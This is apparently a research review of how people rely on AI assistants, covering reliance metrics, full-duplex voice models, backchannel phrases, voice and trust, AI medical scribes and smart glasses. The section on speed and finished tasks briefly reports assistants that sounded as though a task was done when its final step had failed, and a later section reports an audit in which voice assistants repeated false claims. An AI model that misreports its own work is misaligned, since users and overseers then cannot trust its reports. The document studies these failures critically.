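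Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement on what to measure. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decision, which doesn't show how the user reached it. Others reported the agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the AI's. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's own answer already matches the AI's, we can't tell whether they relied on the AI.

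Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this problem by recording what people would have answered before they saw the advice. Their two measures, along with a cruder one, appear in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

| Measure | Cases it covers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | User and AI disagreed at first | Share in which the user switched to the AI's answer |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | User was wrong at first, AI was right | Share in which the user switched |
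| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | User was right at first, AI was wrong | Share in which the user stayed put |

Suppose someone was initially wrong on 20 questions that the AI got right, and switched to the AI's answer on 15 of them. Their RAIR is 0.75. If they were initially right on 8 questions that the AI got wrong, and kept their answer on only 2, their RSR is 0.25. This person usually accepts the AI's advice when it is right, but also when it is wrong. Their switch fraction is 75% across all 28 cases, which doesn't distinguish the helpful switches from the harmful ones.

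These measures suit some tasks better than others. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) notes that when people estimate a number, wrong advice can still be closer than their first guess. A bigger problem for the interfaces in this report is that someone who asks smart glasses to translate a menu has no first answer to record. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first decided on their own, which people rarely do before asking a voice assistant.

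### Why the right average isn't enough

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and the user rejects 10 at random. On average, the results look like this:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Rejected | 9 | 1 | 10 |

A user can accept answers at the same rate that a system gets them right and still be bad at spotting its errors. For example, if a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, a user might accept 90 but reject only one of the ten wrong answers, along with nine right ones. If they redo the ten rejected answers and get them all right, they end up with 91 right answers. If they get only seven right, they end up with 88, two fewer than if they had accepted everything. A user who rejected exactly the ten wrong answers would have the same acceptance rate and could get all 100 right.

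If users know that an assistant is right 90% of the time but can't tell which answers are wrong, they have no reason to reject ten out of every hundred answers. They should either accept every answer or check every answer, depending on how much time and effort checking takes.

A similar pattern appeared in a real experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI model that had seen photographs and technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants rejected 30.5% of the advice, close to the 25% that was wrong, but they caught only about 39% of the errors. Rejecting the same amount at random would have caught 30.5%. Participants made the right decision about 64% of the time, so they would have done better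 by always following the advice.

These people did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little, but they also accepted about 61% of its wrong advice, which suggests they relied on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definitions of reliance lead to contradictions like this because they mix two sources of loss. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the example with 100 answers, the user accepts the right number, so all the loss is discrimination loss, and telling them to trust the assistant more or less wouldn't help them find the errors.

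Mishra and colleagues also showed half the participants what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. These participants followed correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, against 69.8% for the others) but caught fewer errors (35.8% against 41.9%). The extra information changed their behaviour only when the two conclusions agreed, and they seem to have treated agreement as proof. Agreement was not evidence of accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers had set accuracy at 75% whether or not the conclusions agreed. In ordinary use, agreement is usually some evidence, but two channels can agree because they share an error, as gaze and pointing can when one crooked camera tracks both.

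Lee and See distinguish between the calibration, resolution and specificity of trust. Calibration is how well trust matches what a system can do. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A person with poor resolution trusts an excellent system only slightly more than a mediocre one. Specificity is whether trust varies with the function and the moment. For example, a wearer might trust the glasses to read a printed sign in daylight but not a handwritten one at dusk, which gives them some basis for choosing which answers to check.

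### Understanding the request and doing the task

A user relies on an assistant to understand a request and then carry it out properly. If it understands 95% of requests and properly carries out 95% of those, it succeeds about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). A user who judges the assistant only by how well it seems to understand them will expect about half as many failures as there are.

The two kinds of failure also need different checks. Suppose someone asks for a table for four on Friday. If the assistant repeats "four people, this Friday" before booking, they can correct a misunderstanding. If users catch every misunderstanding this way, the failure rate falls from about 10% to 5%. But repeating the request doesn't show whether the restaurant received the booking. They need a confirmation from the restaurant for that, and even then they could miss a wrong date if they only glance at it.

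A reply of "done" is poor evidence that the assistant understood the request or carried it out well. In the two-heater example, the glasses could carry out the command perfectly on the wrong heater. A smooth conversation is good evidence that the assistant has followed what the user said, but users can easily extend that confidence to the quality of its work.

### Is accepting a wrong answer always overreliance?

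The simple definition of appropriate reliance used in experiments judges users by how things turned out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this definition outcome-graded and disagree with it. For example, an AI might recommend approving two loan applications with identical details. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-graded definition, accepting the recommendation was appropriate for the first borrower and inappropriate for the second, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to grade the strategy, so that reliance is appropriate when users can expect the AI to do better than they would themselves.

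Their proposal compares the AI with the person, but the user can often check the AI's answer too. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) includes checking as an action that itself takes time or effort. Suppose that checking an answer takes 1 minute and always reveals an error, and that 10% of answers are wrong. If an undetected error takes 5 minutes to fix, skipping the check loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 minutes on average. That is less than the minute the check takes, so it's rational to skip it, even though the user will sometimes accept a wrong answer. If an undetected error takes 60 minutes to fix, skipping the check loses 6 minutes on average, so the user should check. Checking saves time on average only if an undetected error takes more than 10 minutes to fix, or more than 20 if the check finds only half the errors.

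People seem to respond to stakes in roughly this way. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people were less likely to overrely when a mistake could mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they were judging the sentiment of a tweet. But Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. This was clearly overreliance, because looking up a case takes minutes and the possible consequences were severe.

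Users seldom have the numbers they need to weigh the effort of checking against the harm from errors. They may know how long a check takes, but the error rate varies by task, and nobody publishes it for tasks as specific as answering questions about a user's calendar. They could estimate it by checking answers for a while, though this takes longer than people might expect. At an error rate of 10%, there's still about a 12% chance that the first 20 answers will all be right. An error may also harm someone other than the person who skipped the check. For example, if a manager saves a minute by forwarding a summary unchecked, a colleague may lose an hour to a mistake in it.

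The simple definition still fails, because a person can't be at fault for ignoring a number they had no way to find out. But "it wasn't worth checking" is a weaker defence than it seems from the arithmetic, because users have good reason to check at least some answers when errors could be serious and the error rate is unknown. They may not be able to, though. Fok and Weld use the example of a maze. If the AI only states that a path exists, the user has to solve the maze to check, but if it draws the path, the user can just follow it. Most explanations in the experiments Fok and Weld review don't make checking easier in this way.

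### Do fluent, adaptive interfaces make calibration harder?

There's a plausible argument that multimodal and adaptive interfaces make trust harder to calibrate. People calibrate their trust by seeing when a system fails. A fluent interface makes failures less visible, an adaptive one changes its behaviour so that past experience becomes a poor guide, and users rarely find out whether what they accepted was right. If all of this is true, even careful people's trust will drift away from the system's reliability. Some of these premises are better supported than others, though.

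Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models present made-up content in the same confident prose as facts, so readers can't tell them apart by style. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, though inconsistencies within wrong explanations were associated with less overreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less when answering medical questions. A natural voice, or a label drawn over the object in view, may also increase overreliance.

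Fluency hides errors mainly when the user can't see the result and doesn't look elsewhere. It is much less likely to hide a wrong action. If an interface turns off the lamp instead of the heater, anyone in the room can see it. Pyae also notes that chatbot users can often check a fact elsewhere in seconds, which users of older decision-support systems usually couldn't do.

Variation in behaviour does make past experience less useful. Someone who found twenty correct answers before an update has learned about the earlier version of the system. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a general-purpose model can seem competent at everything, which hides how much its performance differs between subjects. In Lee and See's terms, users need highly specific trust but have little to base it on. However, in the flight-simulation data, *A Sampling Model* found that monitoring took more effort for people whose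 automation was constantly and highly reliable. Some variation may keep people alert, and adaptation may also reduce errors for a particular user. The case against variation is therefore strongest for changes that users don't know about. There's little direct evidence on how people's trust responds to an interface that keeps adapting to them.

The lack of feedback is probably the most serious of the three problems, because it affects how people weigh the other two. If an assistant is wrong 10 times in 100 but the user finds out about only two of the errors, they will think the error rate is 2%. If a check takes a minute and an error wastes 30, they will expect to lose only 0.6 minutes per answer by not checking, when they actually lose 3 on average. Their reasoning is sound, but it relies on the wrong error rate. The less they check, the fewer errors they find, which may contribute to people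 checking less over time. Feedback isn't always rare, though. For example, a cook who asks for a five-minute timer soon finds out whether it worked.

Frequent visible errors can also make people rely on AI too little. Parasuraman and Riley observed that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and a voice assistant that keeps mishearing names could easily have the same effect. Underreliance is also common in experiments. In the used-car experiment, participants rejected about 28% of the correct advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from it, and AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. That rate rose above 10%, however, when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

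Fluent, adaptive interfaces can lead people to trust them too much or too little, depending on which errors people can see. The same person can do both with one assistant. Someone who notices misheard words may refuse to dictate a message that the assistant would have got right, yet repeat to a friend a wrong date from its confident answer about history, because that error isn't obvious. Underreliance can also continue after the technology improves, since someone who gives up on a voice assistant after a week of misheard requests won't notice when an update fixes the problem.

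## Voice assistants

A voice assistant has to work out what someone wants and when they have finished speaking. Developers have used three main designs, which differ in how much of the user's meaning reaches the model and how the conversation feels.

### Three designs

The oldest design is a chain of three models. The first transcribes the user's speech, the second (a language model) writes a reply to the transcript, and the third reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI now calls its responses slow and stilted. The transcript also leaves out tone and timing, which might show that the speaker is being sarcastic.

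But chains have become much faster. According to AI Central's *Quality Has Been Solved*, a transcription model that Microsoft released in October 2026 delivers its final text 0.13 seconds after the user stops speaking, and Microsoft's fastest speech model takes about another 0.15 seconds. The language model between them is now usually the slowest part.

Chains can also be good at completing tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a test in which paid participants spoke to pairs of unnamed voice systems and asked them to complete tasks such as ordering a takeaway. A chain from ElevenLabs completed 90.5% of its tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, which takes in audio directly, completed 89.8%. But the chain that Lin and colleagues tested struggled when people changed their minds mid-sentence, and other chains may too.

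The second design uses a single model that takes in audio and produces audio, as in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. This preserves tone of voice and reduces the delay, but the user and the model still take turns. The software treats a long enough silence as the end of the user's turn, and the length it waits is a compromise. If it waits half a second, it will interrupt anyone who stops to remember a name, but waiting a second and a half delays every reply by another second, even to simple questions.

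The third design, a full-duplex model, can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-Live decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It doesn't need a fixed rule about silence, so a user can stop to think without losing their turn.

Earlier full-duplex models could handle the timing of a conversation but weren't much use for difficult tasks. For example, Nvidia's PersonaPlex, released in January 2026, scores 91.0% for conversational dynamics (pauses, turn-taking and interruptions) on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, but only 19.1% on spoken reasoning questions. Many larger models score over 90% on the same questions.

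### Thinking Machines' interaction models

In May 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines previewed a full-duplex system that takes in video as well as sound. According to the company's *Interaction Models*, the system divides time into 200-millisecond slices. The model processes one long sequence in which slices of input alternate with slices of output, which can be silence. To the user, it seems to listen and speak at once.

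In this design, a pause is a few slices with little sound. They stay in the sequence with the words that came before, so the model can learn that a pause after "I'd like to fly to" is different from a pause after "that's everything, thanks". The model can also speak without waiting for a turn, for example to correct a language learner's pronunciation as they talk or to count someone's press-ups.

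A model that has to produce something every 200 milliseconds has no time to reason at length, so the system includes a second, slower model. When a user asks for something difficult, such as the cheapest way to get five people to a wedding, the fast model sends the whole conversation to the slow one, which can search the web or use other tools. Meanwhile, the fast model keeps talking, takes in any new details, and adds the results to the conversation when they arrive.

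Thinking Machines compared its model with several rivals. The interaction score in the table comes from a test that plays recorded audio to each system. The recordings include users interrupting, saying things like "mhmm", or talking to someone else, as well as other people talking in the background.

| System | Delay before replying | Interaction score | Spoken reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | 0.40 s | 77.8 | 75.7% (96.5% with the slow model) |
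| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 s | 54.3 | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 0.94 s | 45.5 | 96.6% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.59 s | 48.3 | 81.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | 1.18 s | 46.8 | 71.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, highest reasoning | 1.63 s | 47.8 | 96.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 2.14 s | 39.0 | 73.0% |

The large lead in interaction depends heavily on the test. On Artificial Analysis's own selection of tasks from the same family of benchmarks, GPT-Realtime-1.5 scores 95.7%, about twice what Thinking Machines reports for it. Some of the situations are probably much harder than others, and a selection without the hard ones would give nearly every good system a high score. We therefore can't tell much from an interaction score without knowing which situations it covers.

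Thinking Machines also says that very long sessions are difficult to manage because audio and video accumulate quickly (a ten-minute conversation contains 3,000 slices of input), and that a poor internet connection makes the system noticeably worse. According to the company, its larger models were too slow to use this way, but it planned to release larger interaction models later in 2026. Its November model, Inkling 2 Small, doesn't support audio, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*.

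### GPT-Live and later releases

GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in July 2026, similarly handles the conversation and passes harder work to another model, initially GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* gives OpenAI's figures. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-Live scored 84.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. On a test of finding obscure facts online, the scores were 75.2% and 0.7%. Most of the gain on these tests probably comes from GPT-5.5, since older voice models had to answer from their own knowledge. People also preferred talking to GPT-Live in 75.7% of comparisons.

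Later in July, OpenAI added the technology to ChatGPT's desktop app. *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (Forlini, 2026) notes that this made it available to programmers who want to give their computers tasks by speaking. In September, the company let outside developers build on GPT-Live and choose which model does the background work. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that in early tests by Speak, a language-learning company, GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80% less than turn-based systems did. The figure comes from a customer and appears on a product page, but it fits what the design should do, because language learners pause a lot.

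The same page reports that GPT-Live scores 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench. On Artificial Analysis's selection from that benchmark, however, the two score about the same. GPT-Live scores 94.9% or 97.3%, depending on the background model, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 scores 95.7%.

The newest major release is Google's Gemini 4 Live, from December 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* reports that it starts speaking after 0.39 seconds, compared with over a second for the previous version. An optional setting lets it watch a camera feed and speak up when something changes. Aira, a company that connects blind people with human interpreters over live video, is testing this feature to describe new details as they come into view.

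### Mistakes in the transcript

Microsoft's new transcription model has a word error rate of 2.5%, the best of 38 models in one ranking. At 150 words a minute, that would mean about 38 mistakes in a ten-minute conversation. Most would be harmless, but the word error rate counts mistaking "a" for "the" the same as mistaking "fifteen" for "fifty". It also averages over speakers. If a hypothetical system got 2% of words wrong for nine people in ten and 10% wrong for the tenth, whose accent it handles badly, its overall error rate would be only 2.8%. Oviatt's experiments with speech and pen input found a gap of this kind between accented and native speakers.

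Transcription models can also invent text. Because they learn to produce likely sequences of words, they sometimes turn silence or background noise into a fluent sentence that nobody said. An invented sentence is harder to spot than a misheard word, which often makes its sentence look odd. Models that take in audio directly can make similar mistakes, and users may be even less likely to notice them if the product doesn't show a transcript.

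Some dictation tools use a language model to tidy up what the user said, so even an accurate transcript may be changed before it reaches the assistant. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of spoken-style text, this tidying and typing errors. The researchers took questions from six standard tests, including arithmetic, programming and multiple choice, and rewrote them to imitate casual speech, a prepared talk or a dictation tool's edits, or to include typos. They then gave all the versions to five small open models.

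Spoken-style versions lowered accuracy by an average of 9.7% relative to the original questions, and typos lowered it by 3.0%. Much of the difference comes from one kind of edit, so the result favours typing less than it seems to. When the tool compressed the question into concise textbook style, accuracy fell by 24.1%. Without that edit, the average loss for the spoken versions would be about 6.8%. Casual speech lowered accuracy by 7.4% and a prepared talk by 4.1%.

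Removing "um" and "like" from the casual version didn't help. The damage depended mainly on how many of the question's original tokens (the pieces of words a model processes) remained, and the compressed versions kept only 52.1%. Compression altered the meaning of some questions, but it was still the most harmful change when the team excluded those.

The gap between speech and typing appeared when the model had to produce its own answer, as in arithmetic and programming, but not on multiple-choice questions. Letting one of the models reason for longer fixed most of the damage from typos but hardly any from casual speech, and it made the losses from compression worse.

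These results are weaker evidence about real voice assistants than the averages might suggest. Hu and colleagues had a small language model write the "speech" instead of using recordings. The same model did most of the tidying, and a commercial tool with a better model might preserve more of the meaning. The models that answered the questions were also much weaker than those behind ChatGPT or Gemini. The size of the gap depends on how badly people type. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of words had a typo, but it fell by 30 to 40 percentage points on one set of arithmetic problems when every word had one. The finding about compression is the most useful, since a developer can stop the tool from rewriting so much.

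People may also give worse instructions when they speak. In a pilot study, *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation*, Shi and Xue (2026) found that people who worked with an AI by voice gave it more fragmented prompts, and that the resulting work was significantly worse. By contrast, Yelp's chief technology officer says on OpenAI's product page that callers speak in fuller sentences to its GPT-Live phone agent. Both could be true. Someone booking a table already knows what they want, but someone writing a text that follows a set of rules may need to plan the instruction first, and typing leaves more time for that.

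### Other people in the room

Suppose someone dictating a shopping list says "no, not that one" to their child, who is holding up a box of cereal. A turn-based assistant may treat this as an instruction and delete the last item. A full-duplex model is more likely to detect the change of voice and direction, but audio alone may not show who the speaker was talking to.

The risk is greater when a spoken word can authorise an action. Google's Antigravity, a tool for programmers, uses Gemini 4 Live to let them approve routine steps aloud but requires a click for high-impact actions. This is a sensible use of the act-or-ask rule. A "yes" meant for a colleague could accidentally approve a small file edit, which is easy to undo, but it couldn't approve deleting a database.

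### Speed, reasoning and finished tasks

Voice assistants have often been fast because they reasoned less. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live starts speaking after 0.96 seconds at its minimal reasoning setting and gets 71.3% of spoken reasoning questions right. At its high setting, it takes 2.99 seconds and gets 96.6% right. Three seconds feels like a long time on the phone, so a developer might well choose the faster, less accurate setting.

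This trade-off has become much weaker. By November 2026, a model called Phonic 1 was scoring 98.9% on the same questions and starting to speak after 0.61 seconds. Longer tasks are still difficult. Phonic 1 had the highest score in a test of simulated customer service, with only 79.9%.

The time before a model starts speaking is also becoming a less useful measure of how quickly users will get what they asked for. Google says that when a request takes several steps, Gemini 4 Live acknowledges the user immediately and does the work in parallel. It may say "Let me check that for you" in under half a second even if the answer takes ten seconds. Users probably prefer this to silence.

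In the August results from its arena, Artificial Analysis found that people tended to prefer systems that replied sooner. The favourite was Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal setting, which completed only 74.6% of its tasks. xAI's Grok completed 94.7%, the most of any system. In some conversations, the assistant sounded as though it had done what the participant asked, although the final step had failed.

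By November the same Gemini model was still the favourite, but the newer Gemini 3.8 Live was almost as popular and completed 93.2% of its tasks, so an assistant can be both pleasant and competent. However, after a pleasant call, a caller may not realise that a dinner order has failed until the food doesn't arrive.

### "Mhmm" and "got it"

People say "mhmm" while someone else is talking to show that they are following. Linguists call this a backchannel. OpenAI says that GPT-Live uses phrases like "mhmm" and "got it" so that users know it's following along. This raises the question of whether the phrases are good evidence that it is following.

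When a person says "mhmm", it is decent evidence that they are following you, because people say it less when they are lost. Suppose a listener follows what you say 80% of the time, and says "mhmm" at 90% of the natural moments for it when they are following and at 30% when they aren't, perhaps out of politeness. By Bayes' rule, hearing "mhmm" raises the probability that they are following from 0.80 to 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.06), or about 0.92. Now suppose a voice model also interprets you correctly 80% of the time, but says "mhmm" at 90% of these moments whether or not it has. Hearing "mhmm" then leaves the probability at 0.80. These numbers are invented, but in general the sound is informative only if the listener makes it less often when they have misunderstood.

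Voice models can learn conversational timing without much understanding. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia releases open model PersonaPlex*, PersonaPlex learned when to pause, interrupt and say "uh-huh" partly from 7,303 recorded conversations between people. Its low reasoning score suggests that it often couldn't have done much with what it was acknowledging. A model could in principle learn to hold back its "uh-huh" when it is unsure, because people in the recordings do so, but good timing doesn't guarantee this.

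In systems that pass work to a second model, the fast model may say "Got it" before the slow model has received the request, so the phrase can't show that the slow model will interpret the request correctly. Thinking Machines gives an example of an even less meaningful acknowledgement. A turn-based assistant asked to count someone's press-ups may say "Sure thing!" and then stay silent, because it responds only to sound and the press-ups don't make any.

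Phrases like "mhmm" have some value on a phone line because they show the caller that the connection still works and the system is listening. But they mislead a caller who takes them to mean that the system has the right date. To confirm the date, the assistant needs to repeat it back.

Video makes the same signals more convincing. Business Today's *Beyond chatbots* describes Griffin, a Tavus system that generates a talking person on a video call and decides when to say "mm-hm". AI Central reports that in Tavus's own study of one-minute calls, 26 of 54 participants thought they had spoken to a real person. People who make that mistake will presumably interpret "mm-hm" as they would from a person.

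### Does a voice make people trust an answer more?

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a voice changes trust when the content stays the same. In the study, 2,165 adults in the United States clicked to ask a simulated AI system 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. All participants read the same answers, and half also heard a computer-generated voice read them out. The study also varied whether the system introduced its answers with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

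Participants who heard the voice rated the system as more humanlike and its answers as more accurate. The effect on perceived accuracy was stronger for health questions and weaker for medication and careers. But the voice had no overall effect on how trustworthy people found the system, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. It made little difference whether the system said "I", except that doing so made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers seem less accurate and more risky.

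So the voice changed one belief about the answers but not what people planned to do about them. The experiment can't show whether people would have checked the answers, because they only stated an intention and had no personal stake in the questions. They also had text as well as the voice. Someone listening to smart glasses has no text to reread, so checking takes more effort, and they might do it less often than these participants expected to.

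How well a system performs can matter more than its voice. Cohn and colleagues cite an experiment by Torre and colleagues in which people invested more money with a computer system when it had a standard southern British accent than when it had a regional one. This happened only when the system was giving them good returns.

The pilot by Shi and Xue also measured calibration. The gap between trust and quality was wider with voice, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and could easily be chance. Shi and Xue suggest that voice removes the effort that normally makes people think carefully, while its fluency makes them feel they already have. They also found signs that expertise in the subject reduces these effects. The explanation is plausible, and the drop in quality was significant, but a pilot for an unfinished study is weak evidence for a general claim about voice.

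A voice that makes answers seem more accurate does more harm if the answers are false. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, report an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. For each of 20 false claims, the auditors asked three voice assistants whether the claim was true, asked them a question that assumed it was true, and asked them for a script presenting it as true. Gemini Live repeated the claim in 14 of 60 cases, ChatGPT Voice in 13, and Amazon's Alexa+ in none.

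Gemini and ChatGPT wrote the requested script about half the time, and these cases account for most of the failures. On the other two kinds of question, the two assistants together repeated the false claim in 8 of 80 cases. Someone who sincerely asks about a rumour is therefore much safer than the overall figures suggest, though a 10% failure rate is still high for known falsehoods. The audit didn't put the same questions to the text versions, so it doesn't show that voice made the assistants less accurate. It also took place in February 2026, before GPT-Live and the newer Gemini models.

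### Emotional reliance on GPT-Live

A more natural voice might also encourage people to rely on an assistant for emotional support. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports a test of how safely the model responds in such conversations, based on recordings from users who had agreed to share them. GPT-Live scored 0.82 and the older Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.88 (higher is better), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a second test, which used artificial recordings of difficult cases, GPT-Live did at least as well as Advanced Voice Mode in every category.

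These scores don't measure how often things go wrong in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose hard cases. It built the first test around conversations that the older model hadn't handled ideally, which should favour GPT-Live. GPT-Live's lower score is therefore a little more worrying than it would be on a random sample, though it's still weak evidence that anything got worse.

The tests also grade the model's responses, which can be safe even when the user is becoming dependent. Someone could receive a hundred sensible replies and still talk to the assistant every night instead of calling a friend. OpenAI says it is monitoring emotional reliance over the longer term, which is a better way to detect dependence.

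### Notes from a medical consultation

AI scribes have several of these problems at once. A scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient, transcribes it, and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it.

Some errors start in the transcript, such as "fifty milligrams" for "fifteen". Others can appear when the language model turns the conversation into a note. It might record the mother's diabetes as the patient's, describe an examination the doctor never did, or turn "I sometimes forget my tablets" into "takes medication as prescribed". It can also leave something out, such as chest pain that the patient mentioned only once, while leaving. Notes are meant to be shorter than the consultation, so a harmful omission looks much like a sensible one.

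A doctor who has just seen the patient has a good chance of noticing an examination that never happened. They are less likely to notice the missing chest pain, because nothing in the note would remind them of it. This could also mislead a hospital that judges a scribe by the corrections doctors make. Suppose that a batch of notes contains 20 false statements and 20 harmful omissions, and that doctors catch 80% of the false statements but only 30% of the omissions. The hospital would see 16 corrections of one kind and 6 of the other, and might conclude that omissions are rare. In fact, 14 of the 18 errors still in the notes would be omissions. (Again, these are invented figures.)

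To find omissions reliably, someone has to compare the note with the recording. Doing this for every patient would take longer than writing the notes by hand, but a clinic could do it for a random sample. The software could also link each statement in the note to the moment in the recording it came from. A doctor could then check a dose in a few seconds, and a statement with no matching moment would stand out as a likely invention. The links would not reveal the missing chest pain, because the note has no statement about it to link.

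## Wearables: reading context from the body and surroundings

Someone in a pharmacy picks up a box and asks, "Can I take this with my tablets?" An assistant that only receives sound can't answer, because the question doesn't name either medicine. A camera on smart glasses can show the box, but the assistant also needs information about which tablets the person takes. Both facts are context, which is information beyond the request that affects its meaning.

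### Four kinds of context

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, divide context into four kinds. The table applies them to the pharmacy.

| Kind of context | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | The wearer's history, habits and preferences | They take tablets for high blood pressure |
| Environmental | The surroundings and what the wearer can do there | The box is in their hand and a pharmacist is at the counter |
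| Temporal | Earlier events and routines | They took a cold remedy an hour ago |
| Retrieved knowledge | Documents, websites and stored records | The leaflet lists medicines to avoid |

The wearer can catch some mistakes more easily than others. If the camera misreads the box, the reply may name the wrong medicine, which the wearer can check against the box in their hand. If the stored list of tablets is six months out of date, the reply may sound right but still be dangerous. One mistake can also lead to another, as when the glasses misidentify the medicine and therefore retrieve the wrong leaflet.

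### From sensor to reply

Most current smart glasses have a camera, several microphones and motion sensors. According to Yuan and colleagues, the glasses' batteries hold less than a twentieth as much charge as a typical phone's. Some glasses save power by having a small chip listen for a wake word while the main processor sleeps. After the wake word, the microphones record the question, the camera takes a picture, and the motion sensors help steady the image.

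The glasses or a connected phone can do simple tasks such as recognising the wake word, but the large multimodal model usually runs in the cloud. Using the cloud gives the wearer a more capable model, but replies take longer and need a connection. It also sends a company a picture of the medicine and possibly of the next customer.

Smart glasses reply through speakers or a display. Speech leaves the wearer's eyes free, but if the reply is only "yes, that's fine", the wearer can't tell which box of medicine the system identified. A display can show the medicine's name beside the answer. Glasses without a display can do almost as well if the spoken reply includes the name.

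### Working out what "this" means

Engineers use the term "reference grounding" for the step that matches "this" to the box. In *GazePointAR*, Lee, Chu and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that does this on Microsoft's HoloLens 2, a headset that tracks the wearer's eyes. In one of their examples, someone looks at a bottle of mango juice and asks "how much is this?"

The software searches the question for any of thirteen pronouns. When it finds one, it takes a photo and records the point in the photo where the person is looking. Three image-recognition models then search the photo for objects, text and famous faces. The software attaches text to an object if the two overlap by at least 70%. It keeps up to five pieces of text per object, starting with the largest, because brand names are usually bigger than small print. In this example, the gaze point falls inside the bottle, so the software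 replaces "this" with "a bottle" and the words on its label, then sends the new question to a language model. For "these", it uses a region half as wide and half as high as the photo instead of a single point.

All this took about 7.5 seconds, of which the language model needed less than two. Taking the photo and analysing it took the rest.

Twelve people tried the system in a lab. When they made up their own questions, it answered 13 of 32 satisfactorily. Lee then wore an improved version for five days, four hours a day, and got satisfactory answers to 20 of 48 questions. He had built the system and was testing its limits, so his results don't show how well it would work for an ordinary user.

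Many failures came from coarse image recognition. The software could recognise a car but not its make, and it didn't recognise gym equipment at all. Today's multimodal models are far better at this. Other failures came from timing, which a better image model wouldn't fix. The software recorded the wearer's gaze only once, just after the question, so it couldn't handle "which is healthier, this or that?" because the wearer had already looked away from the first item. Bolt's program from 1980 avoided this by reading the hand's position separately for "that" and "there". Glasses could do the same with gaze if they stored where the wearer looked during each word, but that would mean keeping a record of everything the wearer glanced at.

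Lee and colleagues also asked participants to find a recipe with their own GazePointAR, Google's voice assistant and Google Lens, which searches from a photo. Participants ranked GazePointAR as the most intelligent but the voice assistant as more helpful, and they gave the voice assistant a higher usability score (80 out of 100, against 62). Half of them liked that the voice assistant showed several results, whereas GazePointAR gave a single answer. A system that can work out what "this" refers to may seem intelligent without giving better answers.

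Several participants wanted to know which object the system thought they meant. The improved version often included this in its answer, which Lee found helpful. Wearers of display-free glasses need this confirmation even more, because most of those glasses don't track the eyes.

### A wristband that reads muscle signals

A wearer can indicate an object by looking at it, but still needs a way to give the command. Speaking is awkward in a library, and a camera can't see a hand in a coat pocket. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a wristband that Meta developed for such situations. Meta now sells a version of it with its Ray-Ban Display glasses.

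When someone moves a finger, nerves signal the muscle fibres, which produce small voltages as they contract. The research version of the band records these voltages through the skin 2,000 times a second, using 48 metal pins arranged into 16 channels. Software called a decoder turns the recording into cursor movements, gestures or letters. The band works in the dark and can detect movements too small for a camera to detect. It records muscle activity, not thoughts, so a pinch to pick up a coin may look much like a pinch meant as a command.

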